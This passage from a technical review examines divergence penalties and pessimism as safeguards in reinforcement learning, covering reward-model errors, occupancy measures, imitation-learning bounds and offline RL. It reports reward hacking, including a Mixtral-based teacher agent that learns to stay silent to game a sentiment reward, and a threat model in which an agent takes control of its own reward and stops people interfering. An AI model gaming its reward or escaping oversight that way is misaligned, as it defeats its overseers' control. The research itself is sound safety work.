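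The researchers examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and a normal distribution has light tails. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous.

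Extremes are hard to estimate from random samples, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama, while raising the average score by only about 0.03. This is reassuring about these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Both models are also old, and a heavy-tailed error could still occur in other rewards, such as trading profits.

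Light tails do not explain why optimizing a reward model too far made true quality fall in earlier experiments by Leo Gao and others. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that the reward model's errors are not independent of quality, since the answers it overrates may also have features that people dislike.

Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow if the penalty has a fixed weight. They are more worried about programs that adjust the weight to hold the divergence at a target. Making an already overrated answer more extreme may then raise the score more than improving good answers would, for the same divergence. A bounded reward prevents the score from growing without limit, but it creates a new error if the real goal is unbounded. For example, a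 trading program with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Small steps add up

How much a limit on divergence allows depends on whether it applies to each step or to the whole plan. If the environment responds in the same way to both policies, the KL divergence between their trajectory distributions is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A limit of 0.1 nats per step therefore allows 10 nats over 100 steps, the same as the KL limit in the first table.

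A delivery robot might take 100 steps along a canal path, ending up in the canal if it veers left at least 74 times. Under a reference policy that veers left or right with equal probability at each step, this happens 0.8 times in a million. A planner that veers left 72% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.1 nats per step, but its robot ends up in the canal about 37% of the time. No single action is unusual, since the reference policy veers left half the time.

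The other measures accumulate too, some of them faster. The table shows how strict a per-step limit must be to guarantee that a 100-step plan stays within the limits used earlier.

| Limit for the whole plan | Limit needed per step |
|---|---|
| KL of 10 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Total variation of 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared of 100 | 0.047 |
| Density ratio of 100 | 1.047 |

Density ratios multiply across steps, so a planner that can at most double the probability of each action can multiply the probability of an n-step plan by up to 2^n. This is also why quantilizers have trouble with repeated decisions, another weakness that MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, each with probability 50% under the reference policy. Any given sequence of 20 trades then has a probability of about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that decides separately each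 minute can make one of these sequences certain. If it instead ranked whole sequences and picked at random from the top half, it could at most double the probability of any of them.

Separate decisions are safe if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each one, because the factor then stays at 1/q. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of actions, such as a market panic set off by a series of sales.

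A limit on the *average* divergence per step is weaker still. If the limit is an average of 0.1 nats over 100 steps, a planner can follow the reference policy for 99 steps and use all 10 nats on one decision. That is enough to raise an action's probability at that step from one in a million to 76%.

### Bounding the states as well as the actions

The canal robot's actions are familiar, but they take it to places that the reference policy almost never visits. A bound can take this into account by comparing *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

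μ(s,a) = (1−γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a}],

where the expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The long-term constraint that Li and colleagues found in pessimistic planners is a support constraint on this measure.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the occupancy measure to derive a lower limit on the *true* reward of a policy trained on a proxy. Suppose that the two rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Let G be the improvement in average true reward over the reference policy, and G′ the improvement in average proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If the new policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits, then

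G ≥ [G′ − √((1−r²) · χ²)] / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.

To prove this, we express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. Its average can therefore rise by at most √((1−r²)χ²) under the new policy, by the same inequality that limits a heavy-tailed error with finite variance. Any further improvement in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

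For example, let r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. The unexplained part can then account for at most 0.6 standard deviations of improvement in the proxy. If the proxy has improved by 0.9, the true reward has improved by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. At χ² = 100, the proxy would have to improve by more than 6 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

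The guarantee is smaller when the correlation is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed improvement is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1−r²))/r, where the second factor is 0.5 at r = 0.8 and 0.15 at r = 0.3. They also construct problems in which a familiar policy would improve both rewards, but the lower limit never rises above zero. Maximizing the right-hand side still prevents a loss in these problems, because staying with the reference policy always gives zero. The theorem does not apply if the improvement requires state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

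Penalties on actions alone cannot give a comparable guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for KL, chi-squared and a broad family of similar divergences. Their example relies on a good state where one action leads permanently to a bad state that the proxy overrates. Suppose γ = 0.99, and the reference policy chooses that action 1% of the time while the new policy chooses it 2% of the time. Starting from the good state, the share of discounted time spent in the bad one rises from 50% to 66%, even though the KL divergence at each step in the good state is only 0.004 nats.

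In longer versions of the example, with γ closer to 1 and both probabilities correspondingly smaller, the divergence per step shrinks toward zero while the shift in occupancy remains. The divergence for the whole trajectory stays at about 0.2 nats, so part of the problem is again the unit, since averaging that divergence over a long future leaves almost no penalty per step.

Because an occupancy bound measures shares of time, it can allow a higher chance of a brief harmful event than the same bound on whole plans. Suppose the event occupies only the first step of a plan, which accounts for 1% of the discounted time. If the event has a probability of one in a million, its occupancy is one in 100 million. A chi-squared limit of 100 allows that occupancy to rise to 0.1%, which corresponds to a 10% chance of the event. The same limit on whole plans allows a 1% chance.

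### Results in five environments

Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities because nobody can calculate them directly for a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the state-action pairs the new policy visits from those the reference policy visits. An optimal network outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm, ORPO, uses this output to lower the reward of any pair that the new policy visits more often than the reference policy does. Unlike an offline planner, ORPO keeps collecting new experience during training, so it only has to guard against a wrong reward.

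They tested it in five environments. In a traffic simulator, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic moves freely. In three others, the proxy leaves out the political cost of pandemic restrictions, puts the price of insulin ahead of a diabetic patient's health, or rewards a tomato-watering robot for standing where all the plants look watered. The fifth environment is RLHF, where a large reward model stands in for true quality and a smaller one is the proxy.

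The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Chi-squared on states only | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −2.18 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
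| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −54.7 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 9.07 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested | not tested |

The glucose results show most clearly why it matters to penalize changes in states as well as actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step looks similar action by action, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. The KL penalty on actions prevented this, but it also prevented any improvement. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

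In the traffic simulator, the KL penalty on actions gave a large improvement and most of the available benefit without using an occupancy measure. The chi-squared penalty on states alone barely beat the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, every method fell far short of the policy trained on the true reward. The best method, a KL penalty on states alone, scored −10.24, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and the one trained on the true reward.

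These scores also come from the best penalty weight for each method, chosen using the true reward. The theorem gives a formula for the weight, the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−r²), but a designer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate r. If the proxy is a reward model, Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 0.9 when the model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most 10% of the true reward's variance. The chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights than the penalties on actions, so a poor estimate of r should do less damage with them.

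For the language model, the difference between chi-squared and KL (16.94 against 16.81) was smaller than the 0.27 by which the KL runs varied. Occupancy made no difference because RLHF treats a whole answer as one action, so the only state is the prompt, which the policy can't influence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as developers train language models over long conversations or with tools, where each action affects what the model sees next.

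## When the reference policy is a learned prediction

The worst-case figures for the household robot are all calculated from p, the probability of a harmful event under the reference policy. But the reference policy is usually a network trained to imitate people, and its probabilities can be wrong. If people leave a burner on once in a million days but the network does so once in a thousand, the p in the bound is one in a thousand.

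Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this gap can make a KL bound unreliable for a capable agent, especially in unfamiliar situations. A peer-reviewed version under the same title (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repeats the main claims.

### What imitation training leaves open

Let β be the policy of the people who produced the data, ξ the imitator that serves as the reference policy, and π the agent's policy. Imitation training makes KL(β||ξ) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π||ξ) small. The designer cares about KL(π||β), which can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

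An agent can stay close to an accurate imitator of people and still do things people never do. Suppose people (β) never press a certain button, and the imitator (ξ) presses it 1% of the time. KL(β||ξ) is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks almost perfect. An agent (π) that copies the imitator exactly has KL(π||ξ) = 0, but KL(π||β) is infinite because the agent sometimes presses the button. If the agent presses the button every time, KL(π||ξ) rises only to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

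A sensible imitator gives unseen actions some probability, because a finite record does not show that people would never take them. If a Bayesian imitator starts with a uniform prior over how often people press the button and then sees n choices without a press, it assigns a probability of 1/(n+2) to a press on the next choice. The penalty for pressing the button once is therefore 6.9 nats after a thousand recorded choices and 13.8 after a million. In a familiar situation, more data does increase the penalty, but slowly.

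### A program that switches

For unfamiliar situations, Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator called *Solomonoff induction*. Its hypotheses about people are all the computer programs that can predict a sequence of actions. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(-n), so each extra bit halves the weight. As the imitator observes people, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to what they did. It predicts by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

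Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall in a warm city. Any program that has predicted people well so far can be modified to produce a copy that makes the same predictions until E happens. After E, the copy searches for a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and predicts that people will follow that policy. Data recorded before E can't favor the original over the copy, so the copy has less weight only because it is longer. If the modification takes Δ bits, the copy's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

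The same modification works for every program, so when E occurs, the modified copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. They all predict the same reward-seeking policy, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under that policy. The KL divergence of the policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ ln 2.

To state the result in full, let the *description length* K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. Let U be the function the agent maximizes, h the history up to E, and ξ(h) the probability of that history under the imitator. Theorem 1 says that for any value v below the highest achievable one, there is a policy worth more than v with

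KL(π||ξ) < [K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d] · ln 2.

The constant d covers the code for the search. The term with v is there because the search needs a numerical target to know when to stop. Cohen and colleagues find this term hard to interpret, but v can be chosen to make the product simpler. (They print the bound with a division by log 2 instead of a multiplication. That version is also true but looser than what their proof gives.)

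Suppose the modification takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code. The divergence is then at most 693 nats. This bound is about 70 times the earlier limit of 10 nats, but the agent incurs the divergence only once, and a limit of 0.1 nats per action allows that much after about 7,000 actions.

The bound does not depend on how safe the recorded people were. Even if they would never act anything like the reward-seeking policy, their past behavior cannot rule out that they would switch to it after E.

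Whether this is dangerous depends on whether getting nearly maximal reward would itself be harmful. The theorem shows only that a policy can get nearly maximal reward while diverging little from the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues apply it to an agent that can secure the maximum permanently only by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from interfering. They consider this scenario fairly plausible, and they assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy.

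The danger also requires an agent that looks for the switch. If Δ is 30 bits, someone who samples from the imitator may see the switch about once in a billion times, while an agent can make it certain with a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers, defend imitation without such an agent in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of people would threaten human extinction, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behavior.

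### Why more data barely helps

Recording more behavior raises the penalty for the switch only because it leaves fewer simple events that are still new. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in the second month of your life. The recent one probably takes longer to describe, but not by much.

They prove that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching any future time step is such an event, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. After a billion steps, the agent can wait for step 2³⁰, and writing the exponent 30 takes 5 bits. After a billion billion steps, it can wait for step 2⁶⁰, whose exponent takes 6 bits. A billion times as much data therefore adds about one bit (0.7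 nats) to this part of the description.

The agent can save its whole budget for the switch while it waits. It doesn't need to count steps to time the switch if unprecedented events happen often enough. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

Replacing KL with total variation would make the problem worse. Total variation penalizes moving probability to any action equally, so a planner moves as much as it can to the actions with the highest estimated value. The researchers prove that only those actions gain probability, even when the reference policy copies people perfectly. A KL limit at least prevents the planner from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference policy, but an imitator that allows for unfamiliar behavior gives almost every action some probability.

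### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. In their task, the agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation. The Mixtral base model writes the student's lines and is also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small network rates how positive the reply sounds and gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends after 256 tokens.

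A fixed penalty per nat was hard to tune because a weak penalty stopped deterring the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything useful. The researchers instead limited the agent to 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode and built the limit into its network. The network sets how much of the remaining allowance to use on the next token, and the program then mixes the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount.

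With 20 nats, the agent learned to write nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and the sentiment network rated them neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 each. Empty turns are short, so more fit into an episode. For example, six friendly exchanges of 40 tokens each, rated 0.9, would earn 5.4, while 32 empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

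The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained a run of empty lines, Mixtral was likely to continue with more of them, so staying silent used very little of the budget. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 follows the same pattern, using a lot of the budget to make the switch and almost none afterwards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change in spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of it to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

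The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the larger budget. The teacher did not behave more normally as a result. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget, because more of each conversation took place after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

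They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, treating the base model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

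The experiment clearly shows that a budget of 20 nats can be enough to ruin a conversation, but it is less clear that the imitator's errors were responsible. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that its reference policy does about once in 22,000 times, and with 20 nats it can always do something 22,000 times rarer still. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent has moved further from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral. But they did not measure how common such conversations are. If the rate is higher than one in 22,000, the agent could have stayed silent within the same budget even if its reference policy had been a perfect model of people.

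The researchers also say that the experiment does not confirm a central step of the theory. In the theory, a policy with nearly maximal reward is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is probably the best policy for this reward, but it is simple for an unrelated reason. The researchers consider both Mixtral and their training process too weak to show the full failure. They also did few runs, three at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had not learned to earn enough reward.

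### Do neural networks make the same error?

The proof of Theorem 1 requires every hypothesis to have a copy that switches after E and whose weight is not much lower. Solomonoff induction meets this requirement because its hypotheses include every program. An imitator that assumes a fixed probability for each action in each state has no such copies among its hypotheses, so the theorem does not apply to it, although the two-outcome example still applies.

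Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone building systems to reason ever more carefully. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Sutskever's argument makes the theorem relevant to real networks but does not establish how large the effect is in any of them.

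Another objection is that an agent in an unprecedented situation won't know what earns reward there. The theorem does not settle this, because it measures a policy's value by the idealized predictor's own forecasts. Still, goals often carry over to new situations better than habits do. For example, a chess program can recognize checkmate in a position nobody has ever played.

Some common imitators make the opposite error. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that output a bell curve over actions. Training makes the curve's width match the variation in the expert's actions, but nothing in the data determines the width in states the expert never visited. In the paper's tests, the curve narrowed almost to a point in those states, although a wider curve would have reflected the lack of data.

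This makes the KL penalty very large. If the agent's curve and the reference curve both have width σ and their centers are one unit apart, the divergence grows from 0.5 nats at σ = 1 to 50 at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01. The penalty then ties the agent to the network's prediction in the states where that prediction is worst. The penalty can also make training unstable because its gradient grows without limit as σ shrinks.

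Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from its data. Agents trained with this reference did much better on simulated movement tasks and on tasks with a robot hand, such as opening a door. They argue that the penalty should weaken as the agent moves further from the demonstrations, so setting a minimum width for the network's curve would not have been enough.

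This remedy loosens the bound in unfamiliar states, which is where Cohen and colleagues want it to hold. Rudner and colleagues assume that the reward is right and that the agent can learn by trial and error, so a loose bound gives it room to improve. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is wrong in ways a capable agent will exploit. An imitator with accurate uncertainty estimates is much better suited to helping an agent improve than to keeping it from exploiting a wrong reward.

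Later experiments with language models tested how well a KL penalty prevents *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model but worsened those trained on a reward model that had learned to give cautious scores. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty learned to exploit its grader, with a hacking rate of 49.8% under one type of prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained base model's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that penalizing large gradients worked better than a KL penalty in several kinds of training.

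A KL penalty toward a learned reference can therefore prevent harm, though sometimes by preventing most of the learning. We can't tell from these results how much of the remaining harm comes from errors in the reference, because nobody knows exactly how likely the people who wrote a language model's training text were to write any given passage. A more direct test could replace the people with a program whose probabilities are known, train an imitator on its output, and measure how far an agent moves from the program and from the imitator.

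### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL bound and replace the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also weighs many models of the people it observes. But it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, rather than averaging the models' predictions. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability, a person is asked to choose the action.

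Suppose three equally weighted models are still plausible for a driver.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Steer left | 30% | 40% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| Steer right | 0 | 0 | 3% | 1% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 10% |

An agent that always steers right has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the average of the plausible models' probabilities. Its divergence from the lowest of those probabilities is infinite, because that reference gives an action nonzero probability only if all the plausible models do.

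The guarantee follows in one step. If the true policy β is among the plausible models, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed its probability under β. The ratio of π to the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as the ratio of π to β, so KL(π||imitator) ≥ KL(π||β). An agent that stays within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the people themselves. (In the phrase behind the paper's title, an ordinary imitator forbids what "I wouldn't do", while this one forbids what "I mightn't do".)

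The parameter α determines which models the imitator treats as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the true policy starts with weight w, it remains in this set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α below w/100 therefore keeps the chance of losing it below 1%, but this requires an estimate of w. The guarantee also requires the true policy to be among the models, which the 2021 paper concedes is unrealistic in many settings.

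A smaller α keeps more models, which disagree more and lead to more questions. The probability of asking does fall over time. If |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of its cubes over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Since α has to be smaller than w, this grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. The researchers call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

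Their toy example suggests that the bound is extremely loose. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator considers 531,441 models of her behavior, each defined by 12 numbers that can take three values. With 17 possible actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. But a real person's behavior can't be described this simply.

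### Approximations on unfamiliar roads

The ideal pessimistic imitator would take far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues have no practical version to test. One could train an ensemble of networks and use the lowest probability among them. They consider this a possible first step but hesitate to recommend it where failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

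In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested such an ensemble in simulated driving. They trained the networks on an autopilot's driving in one simulated town. Each network estimates how likely the autopilot would be to follow a given path, and a planner searches for a likely path that reaches the destination. They tested the planners on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns, none of which had appeared in training.

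A single network can give a high likelihood to a path that ends in a crash, and the search finds such paths. The table shows the share of trips completed without an infraction for each way of scoring paths.

| Score for each path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest among the networks | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Average of the networks' log-likelihoods | 84% | 98% | 38% |
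| Lowest among the networks | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Caution clearly helped, although the differences between the average and the lowest score were within the margin of error. Even the most cautious planner failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. Its networks were all trained on data from the same town, so they could share mistakes.

Filos and colleagues also examined the planner's estimates four seconds before impact in 50 crashes for each method. Disagreement among the networks gave a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network did not. A variant of their planner hands control to the expert when disagreement is high, then learns from what the expert does. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but the researchers note that it needs many of them and may forget what it learned earlier.

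*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method for filtering the output of generative models. The method picks one of k models at random and samples an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If two models give an answer a probability of 20% and the third gives it zero, the method accepts it 75% of the time. If only one model gives it a nonzero probability, the method never accepts it. After a fixed number of rejections, the method returns no answer.

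This requires only the probability that each model assigns to an answer, so it is much easier to compute than the pessimistic imitator. But it depends on having enough safe models. The follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a setting in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones and adds a way to identify and exclude the unsafe ones.

Agents using any of these methods sometimes refuse to act. In the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, an agent may have no action that fits within its budget because its plausible models of people differ too much. It must then stop or wait for a person, which is a serious drawback if nobody is available. Cohen and colleagues also concede that any KL bound strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could limit how far an agent surpasses people, and they aim only for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The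 agent cannot take an action, however good, if even one plausible model of people gives it zero probability.

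## When the best action is missing from the data

A planner that must stay within its data can't find a good action that the data lacks. The theory of offline reinforcement learning reflects this limit. A typical guarantee is that the learned policy will do nearly as well as the best policy *that the data covers*, but the best policy overall may be much better.

### What the guarantees promise

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes pessimistic value iteration. This method estimates each action's value, subtracts a margin of error Γ, and takes the action with the highest result. The margin must be wide enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its margin.

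For a single decision, the proof takes a few lines. Let a* be the best action and â the one the program picks. The true value of â is at least its estimate minus Γ(â). That number is at least as high as the estimate of a* minus Γ(a*), because otherwise the program would have picked a*. And the estimate of a* is at least its true value minus Γ(a*). Therefore

value of â ≥ value of a* − 2Γ(a*).

The possible loss depends only on how uncertain the program's estimate of the best action is, no matter how many bad actions it overrates. Jin and colleagues show that, over many steps, the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path.

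A value-maximizing program's loss has two sources. The first is error at the actions the program chooses, which tends to be large because the program chooses them for their high estimates. Pessimism removes this part. The second is error at the actions the best policy would take, which no method can remove if the data contains too little information about those actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy therefore avoids poorly recorded regions even when their true value might be high.

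Many earlier analyses assumed that the dataset covers everything any policy might do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism needs only *single-policy coverage*, which lets the learner compete with any one policy that the data covers well. A common exact version, which Li and colleagues also assume, is *single-policy concentrability*. It requires that

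C = max d*(s,a) / μ(s,a)

be finite, where the maximum runs over all states and actions, d* is the occupancy measure of the best policy, and μ is the share of the dataset that comes from each state-action pair.

Suppose there is only one state and the dataset has 10,000 records. The best action then appears in 10,000/C of them. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the margin is two standard errors, the limit on the loss is four standard errors. (A margin that holds for many actions at once has to be somewhat wider.)

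| Share of records with the best action | C | Records of it | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 20 | 500 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | none |

The guarantee fades gradually as the best action gets rarer, and it disappears when the action is missing.

### Two worlds with the same records

A better algorithm can't restore the guarantee, as the two slot machines of Ni and colleagues show. The records are the same whether the unrecorded second machine pays 20% or 80% of the time, so any method must treat the two cases alike. If it commits to the second machine with probability p, it loses 0.3p per play in the first case and 0.3(1−p) in the second. The larger of these losses is at least 0.15, however many plays of the first machine are recorded.

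A few plays on the second machine help only slowly. Suppose it pays either 45% or 55% of the time, and the data contains N plays on it. By a standard result on hypothesis testing, any method will judge wrongly in at least one of the two cases with a probability of at least

¼ · exp(−N · KL),

where the KL divergence between the two cases is 0.02 nats per play. After 34 plays, this minimum is still one in eight. If only 1% of the records come from the second machine, it takes a dataset of 3,400 plays to include even those 34.

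Mild pessimism is enough to keep the program on the first machine. If there were ten times as much disagreement about the second machine, the program would refuse it even at an average forecast of 80%, provided the penalty on the first machine exceeded (0.8 − 0.5)/9, or about 0.03.

Jin and colleagues prove that their method is close to the best possible in the worst case for one class of problems, and call the learned policy a "best effort" given the data. A method may still do better on average by trying the second machine if both possibilities for that machine deserve some weight.

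### Untried actions that the data covers

An action can be absent from the records and still be well understood. Jin and colleagues' main example is a *linear* model, in which rewards and transitions depend on known features of each state and action, combined with unknown weights. If φ is the list of an action's features, the margin of error is proportional to

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the recorded steps and I is the identity matrix.

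Suppose the features are the doses of three drugs. The records contain 99 patients who received a full dose of drug A and 99 who received a full dose of drug B. No patient received both, and none received drug C. The margin for a full dose of A or B alone is √(1/100) = 0.1 in units of the scale factor. The margin is √(0.49/100 + 0.49/100), or 0.099, for 70% doses of A and B together, and 1 for a full dose of drug C.

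The untried combination is therefore no more uncertain than the recorded treatments. If A and B each give a benefit of 0.5, the combination gives 0.7, and a pessimistic planner that uses this margin will choose the combination. A planner that bans unrecorded treatments loses the extra 0.2, even though its model predicts the benefit correctly. Jin and colleagues' method can choose the combination because it does not require the learned policy to resemble the behavior policy.

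But the narrow margin holds only if the linear model is right. If the two drugs interact badly, the combination may do harm, and none of the 198 records would show it. With a neural network, the designer has no formula for which untried actions are safe to predict. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, note that constraints based on distance from the data may suppress valid actions where the Q-function generalizes well. This happened in one of the BRAC+ tests on Hopper, where an extra penalty suppressed a correct extrapolation.

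### Ten plays on the second machine

Ni and colleagues propose keeping all the models that fit the data and maximizing the average return over them, which is the Bayesian approach to uncertainty. The average can't be lower than the return under the worst of these models. Maximizing the average also gives the agent a reason to experiment, if it can remember what happened and has time to use what it learns.

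We can work this out for the slot machines if we assume that every payout rate for the second machine is equally likely at first, and that the agent has 100 plays, as in the paper. A simple strategy is to play the second machine ten times, stay with it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise return to the first machine.

| True payout rate of the second machine | Average payout, first machine only | Average payout with ten test plays |
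|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Testing yields an average of 0.60 per play over all payout rates. The gain comes entirely from the 90 plays after the test. With only one play, both machines have an expected payout of 0.5, so there is no reason to prefer the unfamiliar one.

Ni and colleagues also try to show this advantage in general. Both approaches need a measure of how much larger a model's error can be along the policy's path than on the data. The conservative measure takes the largest ratio of these errors among all plausible models. A single model that matches reality perfectly on the recorded actions and fails on an unrecorded one makes this ratio infinite. The Bayesian measure averages the errors across models before dividing. Suppose one model has a squared error of 0.01 both on the data and along the policy's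 path, and another has errors of 0 and 0.5. If the second model has a weight of 10%, the Bayesian ratio is (0.009 + 0.05)/0.009, or about 6.6.

They then construct a problem in which, by their bounds, the Bayesian policy does better with some positive probability. The lower bound on the conservative policy's loss comes from the hypothesis-testing argument above, which applies to any fixed policy computed from the dataset. The same bound would also apply to a Bayesian policy without memory, so the advantage must come from what the agent learns during use.

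The average also depends on where the weights come from. Nothing in the dataset supports a uniform distribution of payout rates for the second machine. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, the forecasts varied because networks trained on the same plays differed from one another. If all the networks had happened to predict a payout rate of 30%, the agent would have had no reason to try the machine.

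### NEUBAY

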